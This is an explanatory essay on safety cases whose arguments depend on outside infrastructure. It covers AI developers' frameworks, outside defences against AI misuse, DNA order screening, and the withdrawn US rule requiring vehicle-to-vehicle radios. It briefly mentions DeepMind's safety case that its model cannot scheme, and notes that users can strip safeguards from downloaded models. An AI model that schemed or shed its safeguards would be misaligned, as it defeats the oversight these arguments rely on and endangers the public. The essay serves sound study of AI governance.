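# Safety cases that depend on infrastructure nobody has built

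## What is a safety case, and when does it depend on something its author does not control?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and driverless cars, and AI developers have begun to write them for their most capable models. Usually the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator uses it to decide whether the system may go ahead. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the argument has to be about an outcome. The case must explain why the tests a developer ran and the design rules it followed show that the system is safe enough, and a list of them is not sufficient. Without that explanation, the reader should presume that the system is not safe enough.

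Some of these arguments have an external dependency, which is something outside the author's control that must work for the argument to hold. For example, a carmaker may rely on radio messages from other cars, or an AI company on a public registry where people can look up who is responsible for a piece of software. An external dependency is a missing dependency if it is not working at the scale the argument requires when the system goes into use.

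### The parts of the argument

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. The top claim in a safety case is that the system is safe enough. Narrower claims support it, and they rest on evidence such as test results, analyses and inspection records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the claims to each other and to the evidence. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes a trail from claims through arguments to evidence.

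Many authors draw this trail as a diagram. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the notation that is standard in Britain. Rectangles hold claims, and circles hold references to evidence. The claims drawn beneath a parent claim must together be enough to establish it. Ovals hold assumptions. The Club defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement", so the author offers no support for it, but the argument fails if it is false.

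*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for making safety arguments more rigorous, is stricter about assumptions. It treats each one as a "side claim" that needs evidence like any other claim. If a safety case depends on an external registry, its author can write "a registry exists" in an assumption oval and the diagram will be valid, but *Assurance 2.0* also requires evidence that the registry exists.

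A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish evidence that is too weak or irrelevant (an undercutting defeater) from evidence that contradicts the claim (a rebutting defeater). Their example of an undercutting defeater is a checking tool that engineers validated against last year's version of a product, whose requirements have since changed. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro provides an example of a rebutting defeater. One of its premises was that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a counterexample. A single faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, exceeding the reviewers'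 $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow a safety case to leave some doubts unresolved, provided that its author has examined each one, has made a conscious decision about it, and can say that none would change the conclusion.

### From nuclear plants to AI models

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally meant following design rules. Buhl and colleagues trace the move away from that approach to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that the rules did not prompt developers to assess the safety of the whole system. Safety cases began to include an explicit argument alongside the documentation in the 1970s, and in the 1990s authors began to organise that argument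 around claims and evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence still requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", in a definition that ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) reproduces from the ministry's own standard.

Buhl and colleagues found little empirical research on whether safety cases work. They cite critics who think safety cases create false assurance, though most practitioners consider them effective.

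The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model gets a supplemental safety case when it reaches a "critical capability level", a threshold at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) had earlier announced that it would extend safety case reviews from public launches to large internal deployments when a model's skill at AI research creates the risk.

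Feakins and colleagues think that the AI field has adopted the term without much of the practice. In older industries, a safety case covers a system from design to decommissioning and records why each engineering decision made harm less likely. AI safety cases mostly consist of an argument, made once the model is finished, that tests found nothing dangerous. Barrett's team could not establish whether DeepMind had used its published case to decide on deployment or had written it as a research exercise. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, regard safety cases as a workable basis for deployment decisions. They also raise a newer worry that, under time pressure and with AI drafting the documents, a tidy safety case may no longer show that anybody understands the system.

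### An invented case: the agent that writes to strangers

Suppose a developer wants to let an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, message people who have never heard of it. The developer argues as follows.

1. The agent's filters stop most abusive messages, but in tests about one message in a thousand is abusive and gets through.
2. Every message carries an identifier for the agent.
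3. A recipient can enter the identifier in a public registry, see who is responsible for the agent, and report abuse.
4. Enough recipients do this that a report reaches the developer within an hour of the first abusive message.
5. The developer suspends the agent within minutes of a report.
6. Therefore no run of abusive messages lasts much more than an hour, which is safe enough, and the agent may write to strangers.

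The developer can check steps 1, 2 and 5 itself. Step 3 is the external dependency, because somebody else has to build the registry, keep it running and make sure the entries are right. The developer does not control step 4 either, since it concerns how strangers behave, but step 4 depends on step 3 because nobody can report through a registry that does not exist.

The removal test is to delete a step and see whether the conclusion still follows. Without step 3, the recipient of an abusive message sees a meaningless string of characters. The developer receives no report and so has no reason to suspend anything, and the messages can continue for days. The conclusion no longer follows, so the registry is an essential dependency.

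In a different design, the agent may write to only twenty strangers a day, and an employee reads every message before it goes out. If that employee reliably catches abuse, the argument can drop step 3 and still show that the agent is safe enough. The registry then only adds margin. Because the same infrastructure can be essential to one argument and only helpful in another, determining whether a safety case depends on it requires examining the argument as well as the infrastructure.

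A diagram does not show which steps the argument can lose, because the notation treats all the lines of support beneath a claim as one indivisible inference and does not mark which are spare. Deleting one step at a time can also mislead. If recipients could report abuse through either the registry or a button in their mail program, the argument would survive the loss of either but not of both. The test also covers only what the author has written down. Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter standard helps here, because they want the claims beneath a conclusion to guarantee it, while many authors settle for claims that merely suggest it. Bringing step 3 up to that standard soon requires adding that the entries are genuine, that the recipient's messaging app displays the identifier, and that the registry forwards reports promptly, and each of these additions can then be tested by deletion.

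### Four states of a dependency

A dependency can be in one of four states on the day the system goes into use.

| State | What exists | What becomes of step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | The registry works for as many recipients as the argument requires | It holds |
| Operating with too little coverage | The registry works, but for too few of them | It holds for some recipients only |
| Promised | Someone with the power to build the registry has committed to doing so | It is false today |
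| Only proposed | A paper, a draft standard or a speech describes the registry | It is false today, and nobody has undertaken to make it true |

A dependency has arrived only if it is in the first state. Whether coverage is sufficient depends on the claim as well as on the infrastructure. Suppose the agent writes to 10,000 strangers a day, about ten abusive messages get through, and the registry serves 30 percent of recipients. If the abuse falls evenly, about three people who can use the registry will receive an abusive message, and one of them may still raise the alarm, though probably later than step 4 allows. If the agent misbehaves only in a language that the registry does not support, nobody will raise the alarm. The author therefore has to know where the gaps are, not just the percentage of recipients served. The developer could also restrict the agent to recipients whom the registry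 serves. The registry would then be sufficient without any improvement, because the claim would be smaller.

Neither a promise nor a proposal lets anyone look up an identifier on the day of use, but they differ in what a planner may reasonably expect later. A safety case can properly include a promise at an early stage. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the case for an early design to be mostly a statement of intent, claims and principles, with key assumptions flagged for follow-up at later stages. By the time the plant operates, the regulator expects far more detail, evidence and analysis. The British notation marks a claim not yet developed with a hollow diamond, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a placeholder reading "something missing here", which stays in the argument as a reminder until evidence replaces it.

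Bloomfield and Rushby also explain why an announcement is poor evidence that a dependency is in place. Evidence should discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure they discuss compares the probability of seeing evidence e if the claim c is true with the probability of seeing it if c is false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The result is near zero for weak evidence and close to one for strong evidence. As an example with invented figures, the claim might be that the registry works at the required coverage. If a government announcement precedes 90 percent of the registries that work and 60 percent of those that do not, the announcement scores (0.9 − 0.6) / (0.9 + 0.6), or 0.2. A trial in which a thousand sampled recipients try to look up an identifier might succeed 90 percent of the time if the claim is true and 1 percent of the time if it is false. The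 trial then scores (0.9 − 0.01) / (0.9 + 0.01), or about 0.98. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on such judgments and prefer "low", "medium" and "high", but the trial would still rank above the announcement.

### Where the system ends

Under UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous vehicles from the American safety organisation UL, an author cannot leave the registry out by defining the system narrowly. The third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), uses the word "item" instead of "system" or "product". UL chose the word because a vehicle's safety might rely on infrastructure, services and support processes that people would not normally count as part of the vehicle. Anything that materially affects safety in this way is part of the item being assessed. The first edition described the item more briefly as "a vehicle plus all other support contributing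 to safety".

Under UL's definition, a carmaker's safety case therefore cannot cover only the car. If the car needs a signal from a traffic light to cross a junction safely, the assessor has to look at the traffic light too. The carmaker must include the light in its argument, even though the city owns it and the carmaker has no power over it.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) make a similar demand of AI developers. They first ask developers to define the "macrosystem", which consists of the AI models and the other software and people the models need to work safely, such as contractors who review flagged outputs. The macrosystem operates in a deployment setting that includes users, online services and physical infrastructure. A registry that somebody else runs would be part of that setting. They then ask developers to justify their deployment assumptions, meaning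 every claim in the argument that does not depend on how the AI behaves. One of their examples is that companies with permission to fine-tune a model will follow the terms of service. A developer who supplies a component to others can turn such an assumption into an application condition, a written condition that the component's user must meet for the safety claim to hold. To justify a claim that outsiders will not steal a model, Clymer and colleagues suggest that independent auditors attack the developer's security and see how far they get. A registry could be tested in a similar way, by sending test messages and counting how many recipients can trace them.

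DeepMind's published case lacks this groundwork. Barrett's team could not tell whether "the AI model" meant only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. A reviewer cannot run the removal test on safeguards that the author has not listed.

Google names one external dependency in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which is a company-wide policy and not a safety case for any particular model. Google writes that some of its safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". If other organizations don't, the claim about society fails by Google's own account, although a narrower claim about harm done with Google's own models might survive. In the same document, Google also counts weak safeguards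 at other companies as a reason to accept a launch, because one more model adds little risk if publicly available models are as capable and have weaker safeguards. The two positions are consistent because the first concerns the total risk to society and the second concerns the risk added by a single launch, but weak safeguards at other companies defeat the first claim and make the second easier to support.

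## Who argues that surrounding infrastructure will contain AI risks?

Google's caveat concerns other companies that build AI models. Many authors argue that society needs its defences further from the developers, in the mail filters, software patches, laboratory suppliers and emergency services that stand between a harmful use of AI and its victims. Nearly all of this writing is public argument in essays, policy papers and company posts, and none of it is a safety case. A developer could still use its conclusion as a premise in a safety case, which would make the mail filters and laboratory suppliers external dependencies.

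### The argument for defending outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They begin by arguing that a model has little information about the purpose of a request. An attacker who wants an employee's password might use AI to gather personal details from social media, choose targets and write each of them a convincing email. No single request is malicious, and the plan that connects them is in the attacker's own code, which the model cannot access. A model asked for a persuasive email therefore cannot distinguish marketing from fraud. Its developer can either block all such requests, which drives away honest users, or allow them. Detailed information about each user would help the model distinguish the two, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject that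 remedy because a system holding so much personal data is itself a security risk.

A phishing email written by an AI model still has to get past the company's mail filter, the browser's warnings about malicious sites, the operating system's access controls and any training the employee has had. Engineers developed these defences over decades against human fraudsters. The defences work the same way whichever model wrote the email, including stolen models and models whose developers added no safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the primary defences against misuse have to sit downstream of the model. They do not object to training models to refuse harmful requests, which hinders casual abusers, but they expect determined attackers to get round it.

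A year earlier, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had argued for a similar position in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), on the grounds that models were getting cheaper to build. The computing for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. A government that wanted developers to make every such model safe would have to supervise smaller and smaller firms, and perhaps eventually individuals. Some developers also release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

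The short gap between the best models and the freely downloadable ones makes outside defences more urgent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability, and adds societal resilience to its main areas of safety research, alongside risk assessment, development and control. If a leading developer withholds a dangerous capability, the public may get it from somebody else within a year, so outside defences need to be built before then.

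Bernardi and colleagues call such defences adaptation, meaning anything that reduces the expected harm from a capability without changing the capability or who has it. They classify adaptations by where they interrupt the harm. In the phishing example, a company can make its employees' contact details hard to find, so that the attack is harder to mount (avoidance). It can train staff and limit who may open sensitive files, so that the attack fails (defence). It can also keep some false documents on its servers, so that a successful thief gains less (remedy).

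The best historical evidence for the argument comes from computer security. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools that anyone can download have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could have used these tools to great effect, but defenders had deeper access to the systems being tested and made the tools a routine part of fixing them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions caused harm. When computer worms first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines.

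It is uncertain how far the record in computer security carries over to other fields. Software companies can patch their own products, and the large ones can afford to, but Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI risks, and it cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity.

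The argument also needs a point that the harm must pass through and somebody to guard it. A phishing email has to arrive in an inbox, but a false story about a candidate can reach voters by many routes. The defences that Bernardi's team lists for elections are correspondingly less targeted: awareness campaigns, tools that detect AI-generated content and, in extreme cases, a rerun of the vote.

### Three strengths of claim

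Mina Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, advise policymakers to start with what a proposal takes for granted, because an untrue assumption can undermine an entire governance framework. With outside defences, the damage depends on what the author has claimed about them. There are three possibilities, in rising order of strength:

- It would help if somebody built this.
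- Somebody should build this.
- This will be there, so releasing the model is acceptable.

If the infrastructure is never built, claims that it "would help" or "should be built" can still be true. A claim that it "will be there" is false, and the decision to release the model loses its support, because only this kind of claim makes the safety argument depend on the infrastructure.

Bernardi's team is cautious in claiming that particular measures would help. They offer their examples to show how the framework works and take no position on the merits of each. These examples include identifiers and activity logs for AI agents, which application providers could implement. The team goes further on adaptation as a whole, urging governments, philanthropists and companies to fund it.

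In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI argues that surrounding infrastructure should be built, writing that "building out an AI resilience ecosystem will be essential" whether AI develops like earlier technologies or much faster. Its model is cybersecurity, where, in OpenAI's account, encryption protocols, standards, monitoring systems and emergency response teams reduced the risk of the internet to a level that society could live with. OpenAI also writes that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, so it doesn't offer this ecosystem as a substitute for safe models.

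In the same post, OpenAI says it wants AI of roughly today's capability to "diffuse everywhere", with minimal new regulation for almost all deployments. It does not make the stronger claim that this is safe because the resilience ecosystem will be built. But it calls that ecosystem "essential" and does not explain what should happen as AI spreads before it exists.

Wojciech Zaremba addresses timing more directly in *Resilience in the age of AI*, written for the OpenAI Foundation. He recalls that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle". He estimates that society took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades to become resilient to electricity, but has years to do so for AI, so it has to build defences alongside the technology.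 His examples support the claim that somebody should build these defences, but they give little reason to assume the defences will be ready in time, since cities burned before they had fire departments and electricity killed workers and bystanders before there were wiring codes.

Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to classify, because they call for outside defences but oppose most restrictions on models. Their opposition does not depend solely on defences that do not yet exist. They also think that restrictions on who may have powerful AI are nearly impossible to enforce, concentrate power in a few companies, and fail all at once when a model leaks or training becomes cheaper. These objections hold even if nobody builds the defences. In the later essay, they write that governments must either invest heavily in resilience or be forced into harsher measures that work less well. This is a "should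 be built" claim, and it becomes a "will be there" claim only if someone keeps their conclusion about restrictions and drops the condition about investment.

### What developers' own documents claim

Neither Google's safety framework of April 2026 nor Anthropic's of July 2026 states outright that a model may be released to the public because outside infrastructure will contain the harm, although developers' frameworks are where one would expect such a claim to affect release decisions. Google lists safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification and bug bounties as measures that could make a release acceptable, and it can operate all of them itself.

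Google comes closest to this argument in a passage about theft. For each dangerous capability, it recommends a security level on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which describes how well a developer protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Google concedes that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks, but it considers security above its "level 2+" to be "likely not warranted" because of "the potential for automated cyber-defense and social adaptation" after a theft. As written, this reasoning depends on those outside defences. Without them, the only reason Google gives against stronger security is that it would slow innovation.

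They are also only partly in place. Automated cyber-defence exists, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a 2025 case in which Google's Big Sleep agent, a tool for finding unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one. The hospitals and small agencies on Kapoor and Narayanan's list lack comparable protection. In terms of the four states, this is a dependency operating with too little coverage, and by writing "potential", Google leaves open how much coverage it expects. Still, the passage sets a minimum level of security against theft, which Google says it may exceed, and doesn't authorise a release.

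Google reasons similarly about models that could manipulate people on a large scale, treating "the viability of social defenses" as a reason against costly security. It reasons the opposite way about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Defences against some of these threats are hard to build, so a leak of the model could be highly damaging. Google therefore does not assume that society can adapt equally well to every risk.

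Both companies also openly discuss a different kind of outside condition, the behaviour of other developers. Google's caveat about other companies extends to model theft, and Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem for the whole field. For its most demanding case, a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, Google's current framework recommends a higher security level and says the whole field must adopt it.

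Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a table that separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. In earlier versions, Anthropic had promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

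The two columns make it harder to mistake a hope about the industry for a safeguard. They also mean that Anthropic needs another justification for going ahead when the industry does not follow. Like Google, Anthropic allows itself to argue from marginal risk, the risk that its own models add to what other companies' models already pose. If Anthropic relies partly on that argument while industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve the risk report. The argument does not assume that missing infrastructure will be built, but it also doesn't show that the public is safe, and Anthropic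 commits to saying so when it considers the absolute risk significant.

Formal safety cases for advanced AI have mostly relied on other arguments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes three usual kinds: the model lacks the dangerous ability, the developer's controls would prevent harm, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Google DeepMind's published case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, is of the first kind. A claim that the necessary infrastructure will exist fits none of the three, though a safety case could still assume it without saying so.

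The same review suggests that unstated assumptions would be hard to detect. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that was scored. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Unless a company states its risk tolerance, an outsider cannot tell how much of the necessary risk reduction it expects to achieve itself and how much it is leaving to others.

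### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The argument for outside defences is easiest to state in biology. Making a biological weapon takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge, and companies that make DNA to order can check what they are making and for whom. Narayanan and Kapoor think that society can best address AI's biological risks at these stages, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes DNA screening and customer checks among its measures for resisting an attack. None of these authors use the argument as a reason for releasing a model.

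1. The model might give a malicious user some help with the knowledge needed for a biological weapon.
2. That user would still have to order synthetic DNA from a supplier.
3. The supplier would recognise a dangerous order or an unsuitable customer, and refuse.
4. Therefore the model adds little risk, and its release is acceptable.

Step 3 is the external dependency. It assumes that the screening recognises what is dangerous, that the identity checks hold up against someone who lies, and that every supplier within the user's reach does both. The last assumption is the most troublesome because the attacker chooses the supplier. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of suppliers screen their orders. An attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 90 percent chance of being screened, but one who first finds out which suppliers don't screen can avoid screening entirely.

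A legal duty to screen would help because coverage in the countries that imposed it would no longer depend on each supplier's goodwill. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites an open letter from that year supporting mandatory screening and recordkeeping, which suggests that the law did not yet require both everywhere. Kapoor and Narayanan also list "better screening of synthetic biology orders" among things to do now. A developer could not treat either document as evidence that step 3 holds.

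The developers do not appear to rely on surrounding infrastructure to contain the risks. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers (programs that block dangerous exchanges), access controls and protection against theft. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, it promises to extend those protections and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. Anthropic puts its own safeguards first and presents the outside measures as something that should be built.

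When such safeguards are in place and working, DNA screening adds a margin of safety. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it. If that model gives real help with weapons, screening becomes essential, because it and the other physical barriers must guard against the misuse that classifiers guarded against before.

Some outside defences make fewer assumptions about the attacker. Zaremba says the OpenAI Foundation intends to favour measures that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. Air cleaning does not depend on recognising a dangerous sequence or detecting a dishonest customer, but it only protects the buildings that have it. Coverage is again a problem, because there are far more buildings than DNA suppliers.

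### Who should carry the burden?

Critics can object that relying on surrounding infrastructure lets AI companies create a danger and leaves hospitals, suppliers and taxpayers to deal with it. Three American civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute, started from the opposite position in a 2023 proposal that Narayanan, Ji and colleagues analyse. Their "zero trust" approach would require companies to show that they comply with the rules at every stage of development, before and after release, and would shift the burden of accountability away from the people harmed.

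Economic incentives give the objection some force. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create. The benefits of resilience are also spread so widely that each party tends to underinvest in it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related point about accidents, which is that past industries competed by cutting corners on safety while they could pass the costs to others, and stopped when regulation made them pay. An AI company that can point to defences someone else will build can pass on costs in the same way.

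Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the attacker is responsible for an attack. They argue that restrictions on a general-purpose tool burden its maker and all its honest users, and fail once an equivalent tool is available elsewhere. They accept that burdening the companies is "morally satisfying", but doubt that it protects people as well as resilience would.

Where a defence should sit and who should pay for it are separate questions, so the dispute is narrower than it looks. A mail filter has to run where the mail arrives, even for someone who thinks AI companies should pay for it. Governments could use liability and insurance to make developers cover part of the cost, and some money is already coming from organisations linked to developers. The OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants when Zaremba wrote, and it has pledged $25 billion over the coming years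 to resilience and curing disease combined. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024 alone.

Paying for a defence leaves open what should happen before it works. A developer that releases a model early benefits immediately, while a hospital bears the risk until its security improves. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the wait could be long in the United States. They say resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, all of which have become difficult as veto points have accumulated over decades, and they call the government's record so far "underwhelming".

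## What happened to the plan for cars to warn each other by radio?

American regulators have tried once to create this kind of safety infrastructure by law. In January 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for vehicles, proposed requiring every new car, van and light truck to carry a radio for exchanging warnings with other vehicles. It withdrew the proposal in November 2023. Chinese factories now fit such radios to about one new passenger car in 25, and India has drafted a requirement for 2028. Waymo has built a large driverless-taxi service in the United States without relying on radios in other vehicles.

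### What a radio adds to a car's sensors

Cameras and radar detect only what is in their line of sight. Radio messages between vehicles, known as V2V, can also get round corners and past the lorry in front. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (NHTSA, 2017) proposed that each vehicle broadcast a "basic safety message" with its speed, heading and brake status. The messages would reach 300 metres or more, nearly double the range of some sensors of the time, and fog or low sun would not affect them. NHTSA expected the largest gains at junctions, such as when a driver turns left across oncoming traffic. V2V cannot help a car that drifts off an empty road, so NHTSA regarded it as a complement to sensors.

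A radio is useless until other cars have one too, whereas a camera works whatever other people drive. The radios also need a shared band of spectrum and a common message format, and a receiving car needs a way to tell a genuine message from a forged one. NHTSA proposed that each radio sign its messages with a digital certificate. A central body would manage the certificates, collect reports of faulty or malicious radios, and let other vehicles block those radios. A carmaker controls only the radio in its own car, so the other cars' radios, the spectrum, the message format and the certificate system are all external dependencies.

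### The 2017 proposal

NHTSA based its proposal on a radio technology called DSRC (dedicated short-range communication). If it issued a final rule in 2019, half of new light vehicles would have radios in 2021 and all of them by 2023, at $135 to $301 per vehicle. The rule would require only the radio, not the software that turns messages into warnings, which NHTSA left to the market. It assumed that carmakers would voluntarily add two programs, one to warn of traffic approaching from the side at a junction and one to warn a driver who is turning left into the path of an oncoming car.

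NHTSA estimated that these two programs would prevent 23 to 31 deaths in the fifth year of the rule. In the thirtieth year, they would prevent 424,901 to 594,569 crashes and 955 to 1,321 deaths. U.S. DOT, NHTSA's parent department, said in its announcement that radio links between vehicles, and between vehicles and the roadside, could prevent or make less severe up to 80 percent of crashes that do not involve impaired drivers. In its own analysis, NHTSA found that its two programs could address about 19 percent of police-reported crashes and would prevent only about half of those.

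The estimate comes from a short formula:

B = P × E × C

For each type of crash, the yearly benefit B is P × E × C, where P is the number of crashes or deaths, E is the share that a warning would prevent, and C is the chance that both vehicles have the equipment the warning needs. Side-on junction crashes killed 1,824 people a year and left-turn crashes killed 548. NHTSA's lower estimates of E were 43 percent and 37 percent, respectively. With every vehicle equipped, C is 1, and warnings would save 1,824 × 0.43 + 548 × 0.37, or about 987 lives a year. P and E stay the same over the whole period, so the growth from 23 lives to 987 comes entirely from C.

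### The pair formula

Suppose that a share p of the cars on the road have radios and that cars meet at random. Each car in an encounter has a radio with probability p, so the probability that both have one is p².

| Cars with radios | Encounters in which both cars have one |
|---|---|
| 4% | 0.16% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 49% |

The radios can help in few encounters between cars until most cars have one, and early buyers have little reason to pay for one. When 20 percent of cars have radios, the owner of an equipped car gets nothing from the radio in four encounters out of five. NHTSA gave this as its main reason for a mandate. It rejected a weaker rule, which would have set a standard only for carmakers that chose to fit radios, because it expected too few vehicles to end up with them.

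NHTSA's tables fit a slightly more detailed version of the formula, because they separate cars with a radio from cars that also have the warning software. The agency projected that by 2030, 55.8 percent of vehicles would have radios and 33.7 percent would have the software as well. In a left-turn encounter, the turning car needs the software, but the oncoming car only has to broadcast. Multiplying 0.558 by 0.337 gives 18.8 percent, and NHTSA's table has 18.77. At a crossroads, a warning to either driver may be enough, so the calculation takes the encounters in which both cars have radios and subtracts those in which neither has the software. That gives 0.558² − 0.221², or about 26 percent, which matches NHTSA's figure.

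People keep cars for many years, so the share of all cars with radios lags behind the share of new cars with them. In NHTSA's projection, every new vehicle has a radio from 2023, but only 27.4 percent of all vehicles have one in 2025, and both vehicles have one in only 7.5 percent of encounters. The share of all vehicles with radios does not reach 90 percent until about 2040. NHTSA expected total benefits to overtake total costs between 2029 and 2032, so by its own estimate the rule would have had to stay in force for about a decade before it paid for itself.

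Cars don't meet at random, and this can raise the share of encounters in which they can warn each other. Suppose 4 percent of a country's cars have radios, all in cities that hold a tenth of its cars, so that 40 percent of city cars have them. If city cars meet only each other, the radios cover 16 percent of encounters there and 1.6 percent nationally, ten times the 0.16 percent that the formula gives. Incompatible radios lower the share. If 20 percent of cars have radios, split evenly between two incompatible technologies, the covered share is 0.1² + 0.1², or 2 percent instead of 4.

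### How the proposal lost its spectrum

NHTSA could write a standard for cars, but it had no authority over the airwaves. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had set aside 75 megahertz for transport radio, and in 2017 it was already considering whether to open the band to other devices. NHTSA estimated that a single megahertz used for Wi-Fi would be worth between $1.9 billion and $3.4 billion over the period to 2050. At that rate, 45 megahertz would be worth roughly $86 billion to $153 billion, though NHTSA warned that such values vary a great deal from band to band.

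In November 2020 the FCC reassigned the lower 45 megahertz to unlicensed devices. It kept the upper 30 megahertz for transport but required users to move from DSRC to C-V2X, as it recalled in its final rules four years later. C-V2X comes from the mobile phone industry, but cars can use it to message each other directly, without a phone mast. Existing DSRC operators had a year to retune or replace their equipment, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Allowing unlicensed use in the 5.9 GHz band*, but the procedures for the full change of technology did not yet exist. That same year the Cadillac CTS, which carried a DSRC radio, went out of production, and Microwave Journal's *The Challenges and Opportunities with Implementing V2X* reports a considerable dip in the number of new North American vehicles with any such radio.

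NHTSA had written all its technical requirements around DSRC, and would have allowed other technologies only if they could exchange messages with it. The FCC's decision removed the basis for those requirements as well as more than half the spectrum. Three years later, NHTSA withdrew the proposal. In its Federal Register notice (2023), it cited the new technology and spectrum rules and concluded that it could not reasonably revise the proposal at that time. It did not say that the radios had failed in tests or that the estimate of lives saved was wrong. NHTSA still believed that V2V held "tremendous promise", and most of the organisations that commented on the proposal supported a mandate.

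American V2V never got beyond "only proposed", one of the four states of a dependency. Someone writing a safety case in 2018 could still easily have cited an official document with a phase-in schedule, a price per car and an estimate of deaths avoided, and concluded that every new car would be broadcasting by 2023. But the document also mentioned that another agency might change the spectrum, so a careful author would have had to treat that agency's consent as a separate dependency.

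The FCC issued its final rules for C-V2X in 2024. Remaining roadside units that use DSRC, the technology at the centre of the 2017 proposal, may operate until 14 December 2026. The FCC will then delete them from its licences.

### Targets without a mandate

The U.S. Department of Transportation made a second attempt in 2024 with a national plan, *Saving Lives with Connectivity*. The plan covers V2X, which includes radio links between vehicles and anything else on the road, such as traffic lights and pedestrians' phones. By 2028 the department wants V2X on 20 percent of the National Highway System and at 25 percent of junctions with traffic lights in the 75 largest metropolitan areas. It also wants two carmakers to commit to fitting compatible radios by the 2028 model year. According to the plan, these targets "do not imply a legislative/regulatory mandate or dedicated federal funding".

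The vehicle target is weak because it counts commitments, so two announcements could meet it before any customer has bought a car with a radio. The department hopes for five compatible models by 2031 and six carmakers with compatible vehicles in production by 2036. Under the 2017 proposal, every new light vehicle would have had a radio by 2023.

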